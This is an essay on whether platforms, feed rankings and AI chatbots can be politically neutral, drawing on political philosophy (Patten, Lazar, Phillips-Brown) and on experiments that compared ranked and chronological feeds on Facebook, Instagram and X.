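Perfectionists doubt that neutrality is achievable and also reject it as a goal. They hold that a state may encourage valuable ways of life and discourage worthless ones. Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, argues that it must. The policies are often mild, such as subsidies for the arts and taxes on gambling. Perfectionists need not believe in a single best life. Raz, for example, was also a value pluralist, so he could approve of a state that supported both monks and musicians.

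Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz* that Raz also combined perfectionism with liberalism by giving autonomy a central place. Raz thought that people cannot direct their own lives without an adequate range of valuable options, and that a state may have to act to provide them. Patten replies that modern societies already offer thousands of options, but that people lack access to them because of poverty or discrimination. That reply is less convincing for the video service. It may hold ten million videos, but a teenager whose home page shows only pranks has a narrow range of options in practice.

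Patten's own objection to perfectionism is that it is unfair. He thinks people have an interest in living by the conception of the good they actually hold, and that the state should give them a fair opportunity to do so. Suppose the managers decide that learning a craft is better than watching pranks, and promote craft videos accordingly. Some viewers switch and are better off. Others still prefer pranks and are worse off, because the audience has shrunk and the best prank-makers have left. If the managers were right, these viewers already had the less valuable pastime, and now they have a poorer version of it. Patten makes the same point about opera subsidies, which could raise ticket prices for people who still prefer musicals.

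This objection doesn't rule out perfectionism altogether. Patten treats neutrality as a weighty reason that other reasons can outweigh, and he accepts that a small subsidy might be justified if it saved opera from disappearing. He also doubts that real governments can reliably tell which ways of life are valuable. That doubt is stronger for a company that earns money from viewing, since it has an incentive to conclude that the most watched videos are the most valuable.

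### From states to platforms

Patten says the reason for neutrality doesn't apply to individuals in the same way as to governments. His main example is a town that taxes everybody to build a lacrosse stadium, so people who dislike lacrosse have to pay for others' enjoyment of it. A video service cannot tax anyone, and a viewer who dislikes its selection can cancel.

Kymlicka's view gives companies another defence. He wanted people to judge ways of life in civil society, through churches, clubs and the arts, without the state backing any particular way of life. A video service could claim to be part of civil society, in which case a neutral state should leave it free to promote its own ideals.

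Fisher and colleagues, however, hold that the principles also apply to private companies that develop AI. Lazar gives a reason to think so in his lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024). He defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms of an institution or community, which platforms do for their users. He accepts that the stakes are lower than with states, since losing a Google account is far less serious than being sent to war. But platforms affect basic interests in information and communication, and a decision with a small effect on each user can have a large total effect across a billion users.

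This shows that platforms owe their users some justification, but not yet that they owe them neutrality. If Patten's argument depends on people having to pay for ideals they reject, then a platform's duty to be neutral should depend on how easily its users can leave. A viewer who can find the same films elsewhere is like a customer choosing between shops. A family whose congregation organises on one service is more like a taxpayer, because leaving would mean losing touch with the congregation.

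Lazar thinks neutrality of justification is a good ideal for states but harder for platforms to achieve. Legislators can forbid the worst conduct and take no position on the rest, but platform designers have to make far more judgements, because they decide what users can do at all and then which videos to make prominent. Lazar also thinks that a company which knowingly provides the means for an activity endorses it more than a state that merely fails to prevent it. People can sing in the street without the law's help, but they can livestream only because somebody built the feature. Finally, neutral laws are appealing partly because people left to themselves often produce tolerable results, whereas Lazar believes that hands-off platforms invariably become toxic.

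The number of decisions doesn't matter much by itself, since an engineer can make a thousand choices about loading times without ranking anybody's way of life. A service that lets people upload both sermons and attacks on sermons doesn't thereby endorse either, just as the town in Patten's example opened its playing field to every sport without recommending any. Lazar is more persuasive about responsibility for results. A state can say that a religion declined because people freely left it. But the video service chose the order in which people saw the alternatives, so it can't attribute a decline in sermon-watching entirely to its viewers.

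### Lazar's shared interests

Lazar concludes that platforms should aim for what he calls liberal pluralism instead of neutrality. He objects to a company simply deciding what kind of communication is good for people. He thinks giving users whatever they seem to want is no better, because that approach produced the present problems and platforms shape the preferences they measure. Showing posts in chronological order would let a platform avoid judging content, but he thinks this would give up too much.

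Lazar bases his argument on why people value neutrality. They don't want others to restrict their options on moral grounds, they want respect for their ability to reach their own reasonable views, and they want a share in decisions about common rules. He thinks a platform can serve these concerns better by directing attention well than by refusing to judge, and that it should promote interests people have whatever else they value. Rawls called goods of this kind primary goods, and his examples included rights and income.

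Lazar's list for communication is longer than one might expect:

- People want others to acknowledge them, converse with them and treat them as equals.
- They use communication to gain knowledge, act together, form an identity and enjoy themselves.
- They share an interest in "civic robustness", the ability of people who are subject to some power to find one another and hold it to account.

He is less sure that everyone shares the interest in a vibrant creative economy, and accepts that people will dispute what counts as deception or manipulation. Democratic authorisation would have to make up for whatever remains controversial.

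Most of the groups on the video service could accept this list, but problems arise when the service acts on it. Members of a congregation in which only ordained men may teach want knowledge and companionship as much as anyone does. But if the service's model ranks discussions higher when everyone speaks on equal terms, a hobbyists' forum will rank above a sermon. Lazar counts communicating as equals among the bases of self-respect, while members of the congregation may find their self-respect in performing the role they believe God gave them.

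Civility raises a similar problem, and Lazar partly anticipates it. The political theorists Joshua Cohen and Archon Fung want to encourage people to defend their proposals in terms of the common good. Lazar objects that privileged people usually find this easier than the people who challenge them. An activist whose family is about to lose its home may not express herself the way a think tank does. Lazar asks only for enough toleration and trust for people to listen to one another and accept a fair decision procedure. Even this is not neutral because, as Fisher and colleagues observe, the idea of neutrality itself affirms tolerance and civility, and so prioritises some viewpoints over others.

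Patten's answer is that he never claimed the case for neutrality was itself neutral. It rests on giving everyone a fair opportunity to live by their own ideals, and a person who wants to deny others that opportunity cannot consistently demand it for himself. This justifies removing a user who tries to drive atheists off the service by harassing them, but not demoting the congregation, which hasn't tried to silence anyone. A platform therefore has a better case for requiring users to treat one another as equals than for promoting videos that advocate equality.

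Even if everyone shared every interest on Lazar's list, they could still disagree about how much each one matters. Lazar hopes that a positive ideal will provide "a common currency" for managing conflicts between goals, but value pluralists doubt that there is one. Suppose the service scores an announcement of a protest march at 0.9 for helping people act together and 0.2 for enjoyment, and a film about looms at 0.1 and 0.8. If the two interests have equal weight, the march ranks higher, by 1.1 to 0.9. If enjoyment counts double, the film ranks higher, by 1.7 to 1.3. Activists and hobbyists can both value political action and entertainment but disagree about those weights because they have different ideas of how to spend a life.

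Lazar also wants platforms to give some priority to marginalised groups, such as by helping their members find one another. He defends this as just, but users who think fairness means the same rules for everyone will not see it as common ground. His pluralism is best understood as a moderate moral position that many people could accept. It is still better than ranking by minutes watched, which also favours some ways of life and which nobody chose for the good it does.

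### Services for one community

A company could avoid some of these disputes by not claiming to serve everybody. A church might run its own video service, tell viewers that it promotes a Christian life, and rank sermons first. Galston's expressive liberty supports this arrangement, and so does Kymlicka's hope that people will advance their ideals through voluntary associations. If other groups did the same, the range of services might be fairly neutral as a whole even though no single service was. *Embracing Contradiction* lists a version of this idea, "neutrality through diversity", among the techniques that Fisher and colleagues propose for AI.

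Lazar allows platforms considerable freedom to set their own rules, but holds that people who have built an audience in good faith should not lose it capriciously. A platform that has welcomed everyone for ten years would therefore wrong the atheists who made their living there if it suddenly became a religious platform.

Separate services also do little for groups that are too small to run one. These groups are like the cricketers, who are free to use the field but can't find enough players. And not everyone in a community chose to belong to it. A teenager in a devout family may have no source of videos other than her community's service, and she may be the one who would gain most from seeing how other people live.

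Lazar's deeper worry is that a group could use its own public forum to influence those in power without being accountable to everyone else. That risk is small while the church's video service shows only sermons and cooking. If candidates for mayor start debating there, the town's atheists gain a claim to take part. The service could still rank sermons above the atheists' videos, but would have a much weaker case for keeping them out.

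## Whether any ranking can be neutral

A company that cannot be neutral between ways of life could still make the more modest claim that its software does one job without interference from anything else. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made a claim like this in 2018, when members of Congress from both parties were accusing the company's search engine of political bias. He said that Google gives people the most relevant information and called this "our true north".

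In *Algorithmic neutrality*, Phillips-Brown (2024) asks what it would take for a search engine to be neutral and concludes that none can be. He extends the argument to any system whose aim does not fully determine its results, which includes most feeds.

### Neutrality towards an aim

Phillips-Brown starts from a traditional view in the philosophy of science, that scientists are neutral only if values that don't lead to the truth play no part in core work such as gathering evidence. A cancer researcher who takes money from a tobacco company and ignores evidence that would hurt its profits fails this test. Phillips-Brown thinks this is because science aims at truth, and the company's profits are external to that aim. He generalises that a system is neutral only if values external to its aim play no part in its results.

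Phillips-Brown compares a system with its own purpose, so a neutral system may leave some groups with much less than others. For example, if the law requires an agency to distribute vaccines so as to save as many lives as possible, the agency is not neutral when officials withhold doses from provinces that a rival party governs. But it could send nearly all its doses to one province and still be neutral if most of the people at risk live there. For neutrality of treatment, Patten instead compares what rival groups receive.

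A search engine that aims at relevance is therefore neutral only if relevance alone determines the order of its results. Not favoring its own services is the easier part of this test, and the European Union found that Google failed it. In 2017 the EU fined Google €2.42 billion for ranking its own shopping service above rivals that, by the EU's account, deserved higher places. One rival was Foundem, a British price-comparison site. In June 2006 it dropped from Google's top three results to somewhere in the 70s, while still ranking near the top on Yahoo and Microsoft. Its founders later started a campaign for "search neutrality".

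Phillips-Brown argues that an engine without any such favouritism still could not be neutral, because relevance has several dimensions. When someone searches for "hurricane", the engine might have to order two pages. One explains in detail how hurricanes form, then discusses forest fires and a little-known storm called Hortense. The other explains hurricanes briefly, then discusses tornadoes and Hurricane Katrina. The first page has more information about how hurricanes work, but the second covers a storm that more people talk about and a kind of disaster more like a hurricane. To say which page is more relevant overall, someone has to decide how much each dimension counts. Phillips-Brown thinks that no weighting is privileged and that the pages are incomparable, like the careers in Raz's example, so the weights have to be based on some value other than relevance.

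The same thing happens in a feed. Suppose a river has flooded a town, and a platform must order two posts for a man who lives there. Post A is a hydrologist's account of which defences failed. It scores 0.9 for informativeness but 0.3 for social closeness, because he barely knows her. Post B is his sister's description of her street, which scores 0.5 and 0.8. Let w be the share of the weight that goes to informativeness, with the rest going to closeness:

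A = 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.6w

B = 0.5w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.3w

The hydrologist's post ranks first only if 0.3 + 0.6w is greater than 0.8 − 0.3w, so w must be greater than 5/9, or about 56 per cent. When w is 50 per cent, the sister's post scores 0.65 and the hydrologist's 0.60, but at 60 per cent they score 0.62 and 0.66. Engineers can't work out from the concept of relevance whether w should be above or below 5/9.

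Equal weights are not necessarily neutral, because their effect depends on the units, and closeness has no natural unit. If an engineer had designed the scale to give closeness scores half as high, the posts would score 0.15 and 0.40 for closeness, and with equal weights the hydrologist's post would win by 0.525 to 0.45. The order would change even though nobody had changed their mind about the posts or the weights.

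The argument has limits. If the hydrologist's post scored higher on both dimensions, every weighting would put it first. The argument might not apply at all to a system whose aim has only one dimension. A video service that ranks by predicted minutes watched comes closer to this kind of neutrality than one that ranks by relevance, which suggests that neutrality towards an aim has little value if the aim is poor.

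Few large platforms have an aim that simple, because their ranking scores add up several weighted predictions. Twitter's published algorithm even predicted whether a post's author would engage with the user's reply, as Bernstein, Christin and colleagues explain in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (2023). They think such feeds mostly serve the individual user's enjoyment, stimulation and sense of control. Companies test each change against measures such as the number of daily users, so a weighting that makes the app less popular is unlikely to last.

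### Purposes and lotteries

Someone could object that the user's purpose determines how to weight the dimensions of relevance. Phillips-Brown illustrates this with Willie Sutton, an American bank robber. When a priest in prison asked him why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. A would-be robber and a priest could both type "Why did Sutton rob banks?" into a search engine, but the robber would want pages about profits and risks, while the priest would want pages about Sutton's character. If the engine could identify each user's purpose, it might be able to set the weights accordingly.

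Phillips-Brown accepts that some purposes determine the weights. But a child who searches for "hurricanes" out of curiosity has no particular aspect in mind, so her purpose doesn't determine them. The objection is even weaker for feeds. A man who opens an app hasn't asked a question, so the platform has to guess what he wants from his past behavior. If he often clicks on quarrels and later regrets it, someone must decide whether quarrels are part of his purpose. The platform could let him set the weights himself, but he would then be choosing by his own values, because relevance wouldn't determine the weights.

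Another objection is that a random choice between the possible weightings would be neutral. Phillips-Brown replies with the example of a newspaper that can interview only one presidential candidate. Two Democrats and four Republicans are running, and the editor decides to draw lots. She could put all six names in a hat, or toss a coin between the parties and then draw a name from the winning party.

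| Method | Each Democrat's chance | Each Republican's chance | Democrats' total | Republicans' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one of six names | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Toss for the party, then draw a name | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Drawing from all six names gives each candidate an equal chance but favours the party with more candidates. Tossing a coin to choose the party first gives both parties an equal chance, but then each candidate from the larger party has a smaller chance than each candidate from the other. If each party had three candidates, the editor could satisfy both standards, but she might still have to choose between treating individuals equally and treating, say, men and women equally. The same choice arises in designing a search engine if somebody looks for interviews with the candidates and the search finds six pages that are incomparable in relevance.

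Search engines also have a problem that the newspaper lacks, because publishers can increase their own chances of being picked. If the engine draws at random from all the pages about the election, a campaign that splits one interview into ten pages gets ten chances instead of one.

Drawing the weights at random doesn't make the ranking neutral either, because the odds still depend on the scale used to measure closeness. In the flood example, if every value of w between zero and one is equally likely, the hydrologist's post comes first four times in nine. Halving the closeness scale raises that to eight times in thirteen. A lottery is still useful, since an editor who despises one candidate can't use it to keep him out of the paper. But someone has to design the lottery, and the candidates will have reason to argue about the design.

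### When an outside value overrides the aim

Phillips-Brown thinks complaints about bias are not pointless even if no search engine is neutral, because an outside value can affect a ranking in two ways. It complements relevance if it settles something that relevance leaves open, and overrides relevance if it puts a less relevant page above a more relevant one. If the managers in the flood example choose equal weights because they care about family ties, that concern complements relevance. If they put an advertiser's post above the other two, although it is less informative than either and comes from a stranger, their interest in money overrides relevance.

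Companies can avoid letting other values override relevance, but some other values must complement it. Companies can choose which ones, and people can object to the choice. Phillips-Brown imagines a company that picks a weighting because that weighting takes less computing power. If it counts popularity heavily, and Black-owned businesses are less popular than white-owned ones, the Black-owned businesses will rank lower. The company needs to justify both the resulting ranking and its decision to choose the weighting based on its own costs.

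The distinction is sometimes hard to apply, because people have to agree on which page is more relevant before they can say that relevance was overridden. A company that has moved a critical article down its rankings can often say that it just gives more weight to recency or popularity. Someone could honestly defend putting either the hydrologist's post or the sister's post first. The charge of overriding is most convincing when a page is ranked below one that is worse on every plausible measure, or when internal documents show the motive.

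Overriding relevance sometimes improves a ranking. In December 2016, Google's top result for the question "did the Holocaust happen?" was a page from the neo-Nazi group Stormfront that listed supposed reasons why it hadn't. A Google spokesperson said that the company did not endorse such views and that its algorithms used hundreds of factors to calculate a page's relevance to a query. Phillips-Brown agrees that the page was relevant, since a page that answers a yes-or-no question is relevant to it whichever answer it gives. For a search engine that aimed only at relevance, the high ranking was a correct result, "if a disturbing one".

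Google later stopped ranking the page because it contained falsehoods. If the search engine's only aim was relevance, this change made it biased in Phillips-Brown's sense, because Google had put truth ahead of relevance. If its aims were relevance and truth together, the change served them. The change was an improvement either way. A critic who said Google had abandoned neutrality might have been right, but would still have had to explain why a search engine should rank pages about the Holocaust without regard to whether they are true.

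A company could abuse this flexibility by redefining its aim whenever somebody caught it departing from the old one. Phillips-Brown therefore separates the aim a company states from the aim it intends. He imagines a search engine that claims to rank by relevance but secretly protects a political party. The engine may be neutral with respect to its secret aim, but the public can still complain that it is biased by the standard the company announced. This is a reason to make companies announce a standard.

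### Showing the newest posts first

Before platforms ranked posts, most showed users posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Critics of ranking often want this chronological feed back. It sorts by recency alone, so Phillips-Brown's argument about weights hardly applies to it.

Lazar accepts that a chronological feed has a moral advantage, because the company doesn't set itself above people by judging which posts are good for them. He thinks it comes closer to neutrality of justification than other feeds do. He still rejects it, because if the platform doesn't filter the huge number of posts, each user must. He finds that tedious and expects people to do it as consumers, which would bring back many of the present problems. The platform would also be less able to limit the spread of abuse and deception, or to direct many people's attention to the same misuse of power so that they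 could act together. And its designers would still have to make value judgements about everything else, such as what moderators remove. He says a platform that accepts all these drawbacks to keep time order "fetishizes" neutrality.

These objections concern the drawbacks of a chronological feed, and someone who deeply distrusts a platform's owner might accept them. A more basic problem is that time order is neutral between posts but favors people who post more often. Suppose a user follows a campaigner who posts twenty times a day and a reporter who posts twice. If he reads half of what arrives, he will see about ten posts from the campaigner and one from the reporter. Drawing one of six names favored the party with more candidates in the same way. Bernstein and colleagues raise this difficulty about any promise of equal reach, which could mean that everyone has equal access to each of their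 own followers or that everyone gets an audience of the same size.

The problem matters for research because a chronological feed is a common baseline for measuring amplification. Lazar distinguishes passive from active amplification. A noticeboard outside a village shop passively amplifies everyone who pins something to it, by attracting readers. A platform actively amplifies a post when it delivers the post to particular people. A chronological feed does this too, by a simpler rule. If a new ranking gave the campaigner and the reporter six views each, a researcher using the chronological baseline would accurately report that it had demoted the campaigner and amplified the reporter. That wouldn't show that the new ranking was less fair.

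Twitter researchers and academics used this baseline in one of the largest studies of the subject. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) explains that Huszár and colleagues randomised about two million users into a study with a chronological feed. They found that ranking amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups. Other researchers later collected ranked and chronological feeds from the same Twitter users at the same time. The ranked feeds contained more emotional posts and more attacks on the other side, and users did not necessarily say they preferred these posts.

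### Switching the ranking off at Facebook and Instagram

Comparing two feeds shows how ranking changes what people see, but to learn how it affects them, researchers have to assign feeds at random. Academics and Meta did this for three months during the 2020 US election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, which Andrew Guess and colleagues published in 2023, compared people who kept the ranked feed with people who got a chronological one. The samples were 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

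The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that Facebook's chronological feed contained 15.2 per cent more political content and 43 per cent less uncivil content than the ranked feed. Posts from untrustworthy sources, which averaged 2.6 per cent of Facebook feeds, increased by 68.8 per cent. People with the chronological feed also spent about a fifth less time on the platforms. Their daily use was 37 per cent above that of the average active American user, compared with 73 per cent above for people with the ranked feed.

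Whether the chronological feed was more balanced depends on the standard. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that it reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded sources on Facebook from 53.7 to 48.1 per cent, and the share from sources on the other side from 20.7 to 18.7 per cent. Someone who worries about echo chambers would see the first drop as progress. But the ratio between the two shares was about 2.6 to 1 in both feeds, so the chronological feed mainly gave people more from sources that belonged to neither side.

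None of this had a detectable effect on political attitudes. People with the chronological feed did not become significantly less polarised, and they knew no more or less about politics. Iyer relays several possible reasons, including that three months may have been too short and that the participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which influenced what they shared.

Meta also changed the control condition, the ranked feed, while the experiment was running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, partly to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy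 share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24 per cent during a period that overlapped with the experiment. They conclude that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of the ranked feed's apparent advantage.

The two figures are not directly comparable, since the teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the periods don't match exactly. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (2024) reports that the original researchers stand by their results. But the criticism seems right on the main point. The experiment compared chronological order with Facebook's ranking during an unusual autumn, and Facebook's ordinary ranking might have done worse.

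### Switching the ranking on at X

Everyone in the Meta experiment started with a ranked feed, and the researchers took it away from some of them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both adding and removing a ranked feed, without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, several months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, X let users choose between a ranked tab called "For you" and a chronological one called "Following". Gauthier and colleagues recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, asked which tab they used, and paid them to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned tab. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey had been using the ranked feed, which was the default.

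Turning on the ranking changed some opinions. Among people who had used the chronological feed, about 25 per cent of those who switched to the ranked feed said that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on it. About 41 per cent had a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33 per cent. Those who switched were also more likely to prioritise issues Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, a small but not trivial effect for seven weeks. Party identification did not change, and neither did affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other).

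Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. That matches the Meta results, but it no longer suggests that ranking is politically harmless. Seven weeks after switching to the ranked feed, people gave much the same answers as those who had used it all along. About 41 per cent of each group had a negative view of Zelensky, for example.

To find out why, Gauthier and colleagues offered participants a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. Several hundred people ran it. The researchers then used software to classify more than 268,000 posts from each type of feed.

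| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Compared with the chronological feed, X's ranking amplified conservative posts more than liberal ones. But liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative posts in both feeds, at least among the people who ran the extension. Someone who thinks balance means equal space could use the same table to argue that X favoured liberals. Neither side can settle the argument with this table, because they disagree about the baseline.

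The chronological baseline needs care because news organisations tend to post all day, which gives them a large share of a feed sorted by time. X's ranking cut that share by more than half, and suppression may explain part of the cut.

Gauthier and colleagues' most important finding for the idea of a neutral baseline is that ranking changed whom people followed. Participants who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, while those who switched the other way kept following the accounts they already followed. The chronological feeds of participants who had spent the experiment on the ranked feed contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of participants who had stayed on the chronological one. Ranking therefore affects even a chronological feed by influencing whom users follow, so that feed does not show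 what they would see if the platform had never intervened. Raz's critics had a similar problem when they tried to use people's expectations as a baseline.

This could also explain why the Meta experiment had no effect on attitudes. If people keep following the accounts that influenced them, removing the ranking leaves much of the influence in place. The explanation is plausible but unproven. People had chosen their original feed, and those on the chronological one were older, better educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control. Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, so the estimates are imprecise. The effect on views of the Trump investigations could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 percentage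 points. Opinion also seems to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents, and hardly at all among Democrats.

A survey of individuals can miss effects on the overall pattern of debate. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models what would happen if users saw posts in time order from leading accounts they had already retweeted. In the model, users engage less, but they spread their attention more evenly over those accounts, and the two sides of the debate become less separate. This is a calculation, not an experiment, so it can't show whether real users would behave that way. But it suggests that a chronological feed could change whose views people hear without changing how they feel about the other party.

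The contents of a ranked feed may matter more than the choice between ranking and time order. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X in which a browser extension moved posts up or down the ranked feed if they expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. This changed affective polarisation, which neither of the switches in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had done. A platform that keeps its ranking can therefore choose weights that make partisans more or less hostile to each other, and time order is only one alternative to its current weights.

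Whether X's conservative tilt counts as bias in Phillips-Brown's sense depends on what caused it. Posts in the ranked feed had about 13,200 likes on average, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. Conservative activists may have gained simply because their posts attracted more engagement. Huszár and colleagues found a similar tilt before Musk owned the company, which makes that explanation more plausible. In that case, X's ranking may have been fairly neutral towards the aim of engagement, and critics should direct their complaint at the aim. If someone at X had instead boosted conservative posts for political reasons, an outside value would have overridden that aim. Gauthier and colleagues' record of which posts appeared in people's feeds isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

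## Which views count as the range to be balanced

To compare conservative with liberal posts on X, Gauthier and colleagues first had to decide that those were the sides. Their table does not include monarchists or people who want to abolish elections. Any claim about balance depends on a range of views, meaning the positions on an issue that a system treats as entitled to be represented. The number of views in the range also matters, because under an equal-time standard two views get half the space each, while three get a third each.

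There are five main criteria for putting a view on the list:

- enough people hold it
- informed reasoning can support it
- it is compatible with other people's equal standing
- it is prominent in reliable sources
- mainstream politicians voice it

Criteria for deciding which views to balance give different results in four cases: the belief that the earth is flat; the belief that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which many experts dismissed at the start of 2021 and governments now take seriously; the disagreement over whether abortion should be legal; and a call to take the vote away from a religious minority.

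| Criterion | Flat earth | Laboratory origin, 2021 | Laboratory origin, now | Either side on abortion | Taking the vote from a minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Out | In | In | In | In, where enough people want it |
| Informed reasoning | Out | In, though many experts disagreed | In | In | Out, if reasoning can settle moral questions |
| Equal standing | In | In | In | Disputed | Out |
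| Reliable sources | Out | Out at first, in by summer | In | In | Out, except as news or history |
| Mainstream politics | Out | In, at least in the US | In | In, where parties disagree | In, once a major party proposes it |

### Counting the people who hold a view

In 1971 Charles Bailey, a philosopher of education, proposed that an issue is controversial if a number of people disagree about it. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, objects that this would make the Holocaust a suitable topic for classroom debate, because some people deny that it happened. In 2014 a California school asked thirteen-year-olds to examine whether the Holocaust had happened.

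A threshold of public support would help decide which views to include. At 10 per cent, the view that the earth is flat would be excluded in most countries. But it is hard to justify 10 per cent over 5 or 20, and the result depends on which public the pollsters ask. A view can also pass the threshold without being true. By the summer of 2021, about half of Americans told pollsters that the coronavirus had come from a laboratory, which was a good reason for a news service to discuss the idea but not evidence for it.

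Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, counts a position as significant if many people hold it or it affects many people. He thinks a chatbot that hedged whenever the shape of the earth came up would be tiresome. But if the user is a flat-earther, Stray would have it include the best arguments for a flat earth, since leaving them out would be disrespectful and the arguments for a round earth should win anyway. If an important policy ever depended on the question, he thinks even people who believe in a round earth should perhaps see both cases.

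Letting the range depend on who is asking is polite, and probably better at changing minds than flatly dismissing a user's view. But a chatbot then has to guess what each user believes, and two neighbours who ask the same question may come away with different ideas of what is in dispute. Stray also points out that someone could plant material in a model's training data to make a position look more popular than it is.

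### What informed reasoning can support

Robert Dearden, another philosopher of education, rejected deciding this by headcount. In 1981 he proposed that teachers should present an issue as open only if people can hold contrary views on it "without those views being contrary to reason". Michael Hand has defended this epistemic criterion since 2008. *When to Teach for Belief* (Tillson, 2017) summarises Hand's version. If something is known to be true, teachers should teach it as true. If it isn't known but has enough support to be a live option, they should help pupils understand it without trying to persuade them either way. The same rule covers science, religion, politics and morals.

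Hand argues that if a teacher stays neutral on a question the evidence has settled, merely because some people disagree, her pupils will conclude that agreement is what justifies a belief. Hand also argues that if she persuades them of something the evidence leaves open, she must have used something other than evidence, which is indoctrination.

Tillson rejects both. A maths teacher who makes her class work out a problem without giving the solution doesn't lead them to think there isn't one. And evidence can be good enough to make a belief reasonable without making disbelief unreasonable, so a teacher could persuade people of one answer to an open question by honest argument. He keeps the criterion for what he calls momentous propositions, where a false belief is likely to do serious damage. In his example, a doctor who knows that smoking causes cancer does something wrong by never mentioning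 it to a heavy smoker because the man didn't ask.

Hand's argument about neutrality looks stronger for chatbots than for schools. Pupils expect teachers to set them problems, but someone who asks a chatbot whether the earth is flat expects an answer. If she gets three paragraphs for each side, she will reasonably conclude that the question is unsettled.

#### The laboratory origin of COVID-19

Anyone who applies the criterion has to find out what the evidence supports, but few teachers or moderators can evaluate virology research themselves. Tillson suggests that teachers should wait for expert consensus before teaching something as settled, because their authority on most subjects comes from experts.

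At the start of 2021 there seemed to be a consensus that the virus that causes COVID-19 had a natural origin. A year earlier, a group of scientists had condemned in *The Lancet* "conspiracy theories" about an unnatural origin, and in February 2021 a World Health Organization team called a laboratory incident extremely unlikely. That month Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made. In May eighteen scientists wrote in *Science* that an accidental release and a natural spillover both remained viable, and Facebook dropped its ban. In 2025 the CIA favoured a laboratory origin, with low confidence. A WHO expert group favoured an animal origin but said it could not rule out a laboratory leak without data that China had not shared.

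The evidence changed little between February and May 2021, so the hypothesis of a laboratory origin probably met Hand's criterion the whole time. People misapplied the criterion by mistaking a few prominent statements for the settled judgement of a field. A company could guard against this by checking whether specialists had published the evidence behind their verdict and whether any colleagues disputed it.

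#### Moral questions

Dearden used "reason" to mean the public knowledge, standards and methods that people have developed at a given time. His example was the far side of the moon, which people could once reasonably disagree about but now mostly can't. Bertucio argues that this definition causes trouble for moral questions because it doesn't allow for one age's moral reasoning to be worse than another's. In a society that relied on slavery, a teacher who followed the prevailing standards might have presented abolition as a crank's opinion.

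Bertucio also draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who thought that modern people argue about morality from incompatible premises and have no shared way to choose between them. If so, someone who declares a moral question closed is only stating a preference, and the majority of educators, or the loudest of them, will decide what counts as controversial. The epistemic criterion would then give the same results as a headcount. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy found American teachers who wanted to teach same-sex marriage as a closed question. Bertucio says opponents of same-sex marriage would see that as one more attack in a continuing fight.

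Hand answers that conscientious people do agree about most important questions, including which moral reasons are good ones. Bertucio finds this hard to believe, given the public debate about abortion and euthanasia. But this disagreement is a reason to treat abortion as an open question, which the criterion already does. MacIntyre's view raises a harder problem in the case of a call to take away a minority's vote, because a defender of the criterion has to show that the proposal is contrary to reason and not just unpopular.

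That seems possible. Arguments for disenfranchising a minority have usually depended on false claims about its members' intelligence or loyalty, or on a principle the speaker would reject if someone applied it to him. Bertucio himself thinks teachers should firmly refuse to treat racial supremacy as an open question, so he can't believe that every such refusal is a mere preference. Hand defended the criterion again in *Revisited* (2026), after nearly two decades of objections. Dearden had already admitted one of the hardest objections, that serious people can disagree about whether an issue is controversial, and he wasn't sure that voting or consulting experts would settle it.

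### Equal standing

Rawls gives a more direct reason to exclude the attack on a minority's right to vote. In *Political Liberalism*, reasonable people accept the burdens of judgement and are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and keep them if others do. A man who wants to keep his own vote and take away his neighbour's isn't offering terms she could accept.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* adapts this idea for chatbots as "reasonable pluralism", which means presenting every reasonable viewpoint. Fisher and colleagues admit that Rawls deliberately left "reasonable" vague and that people will dispute its definition. They also warn that trying to include everything makes an answer long and hard to follow.

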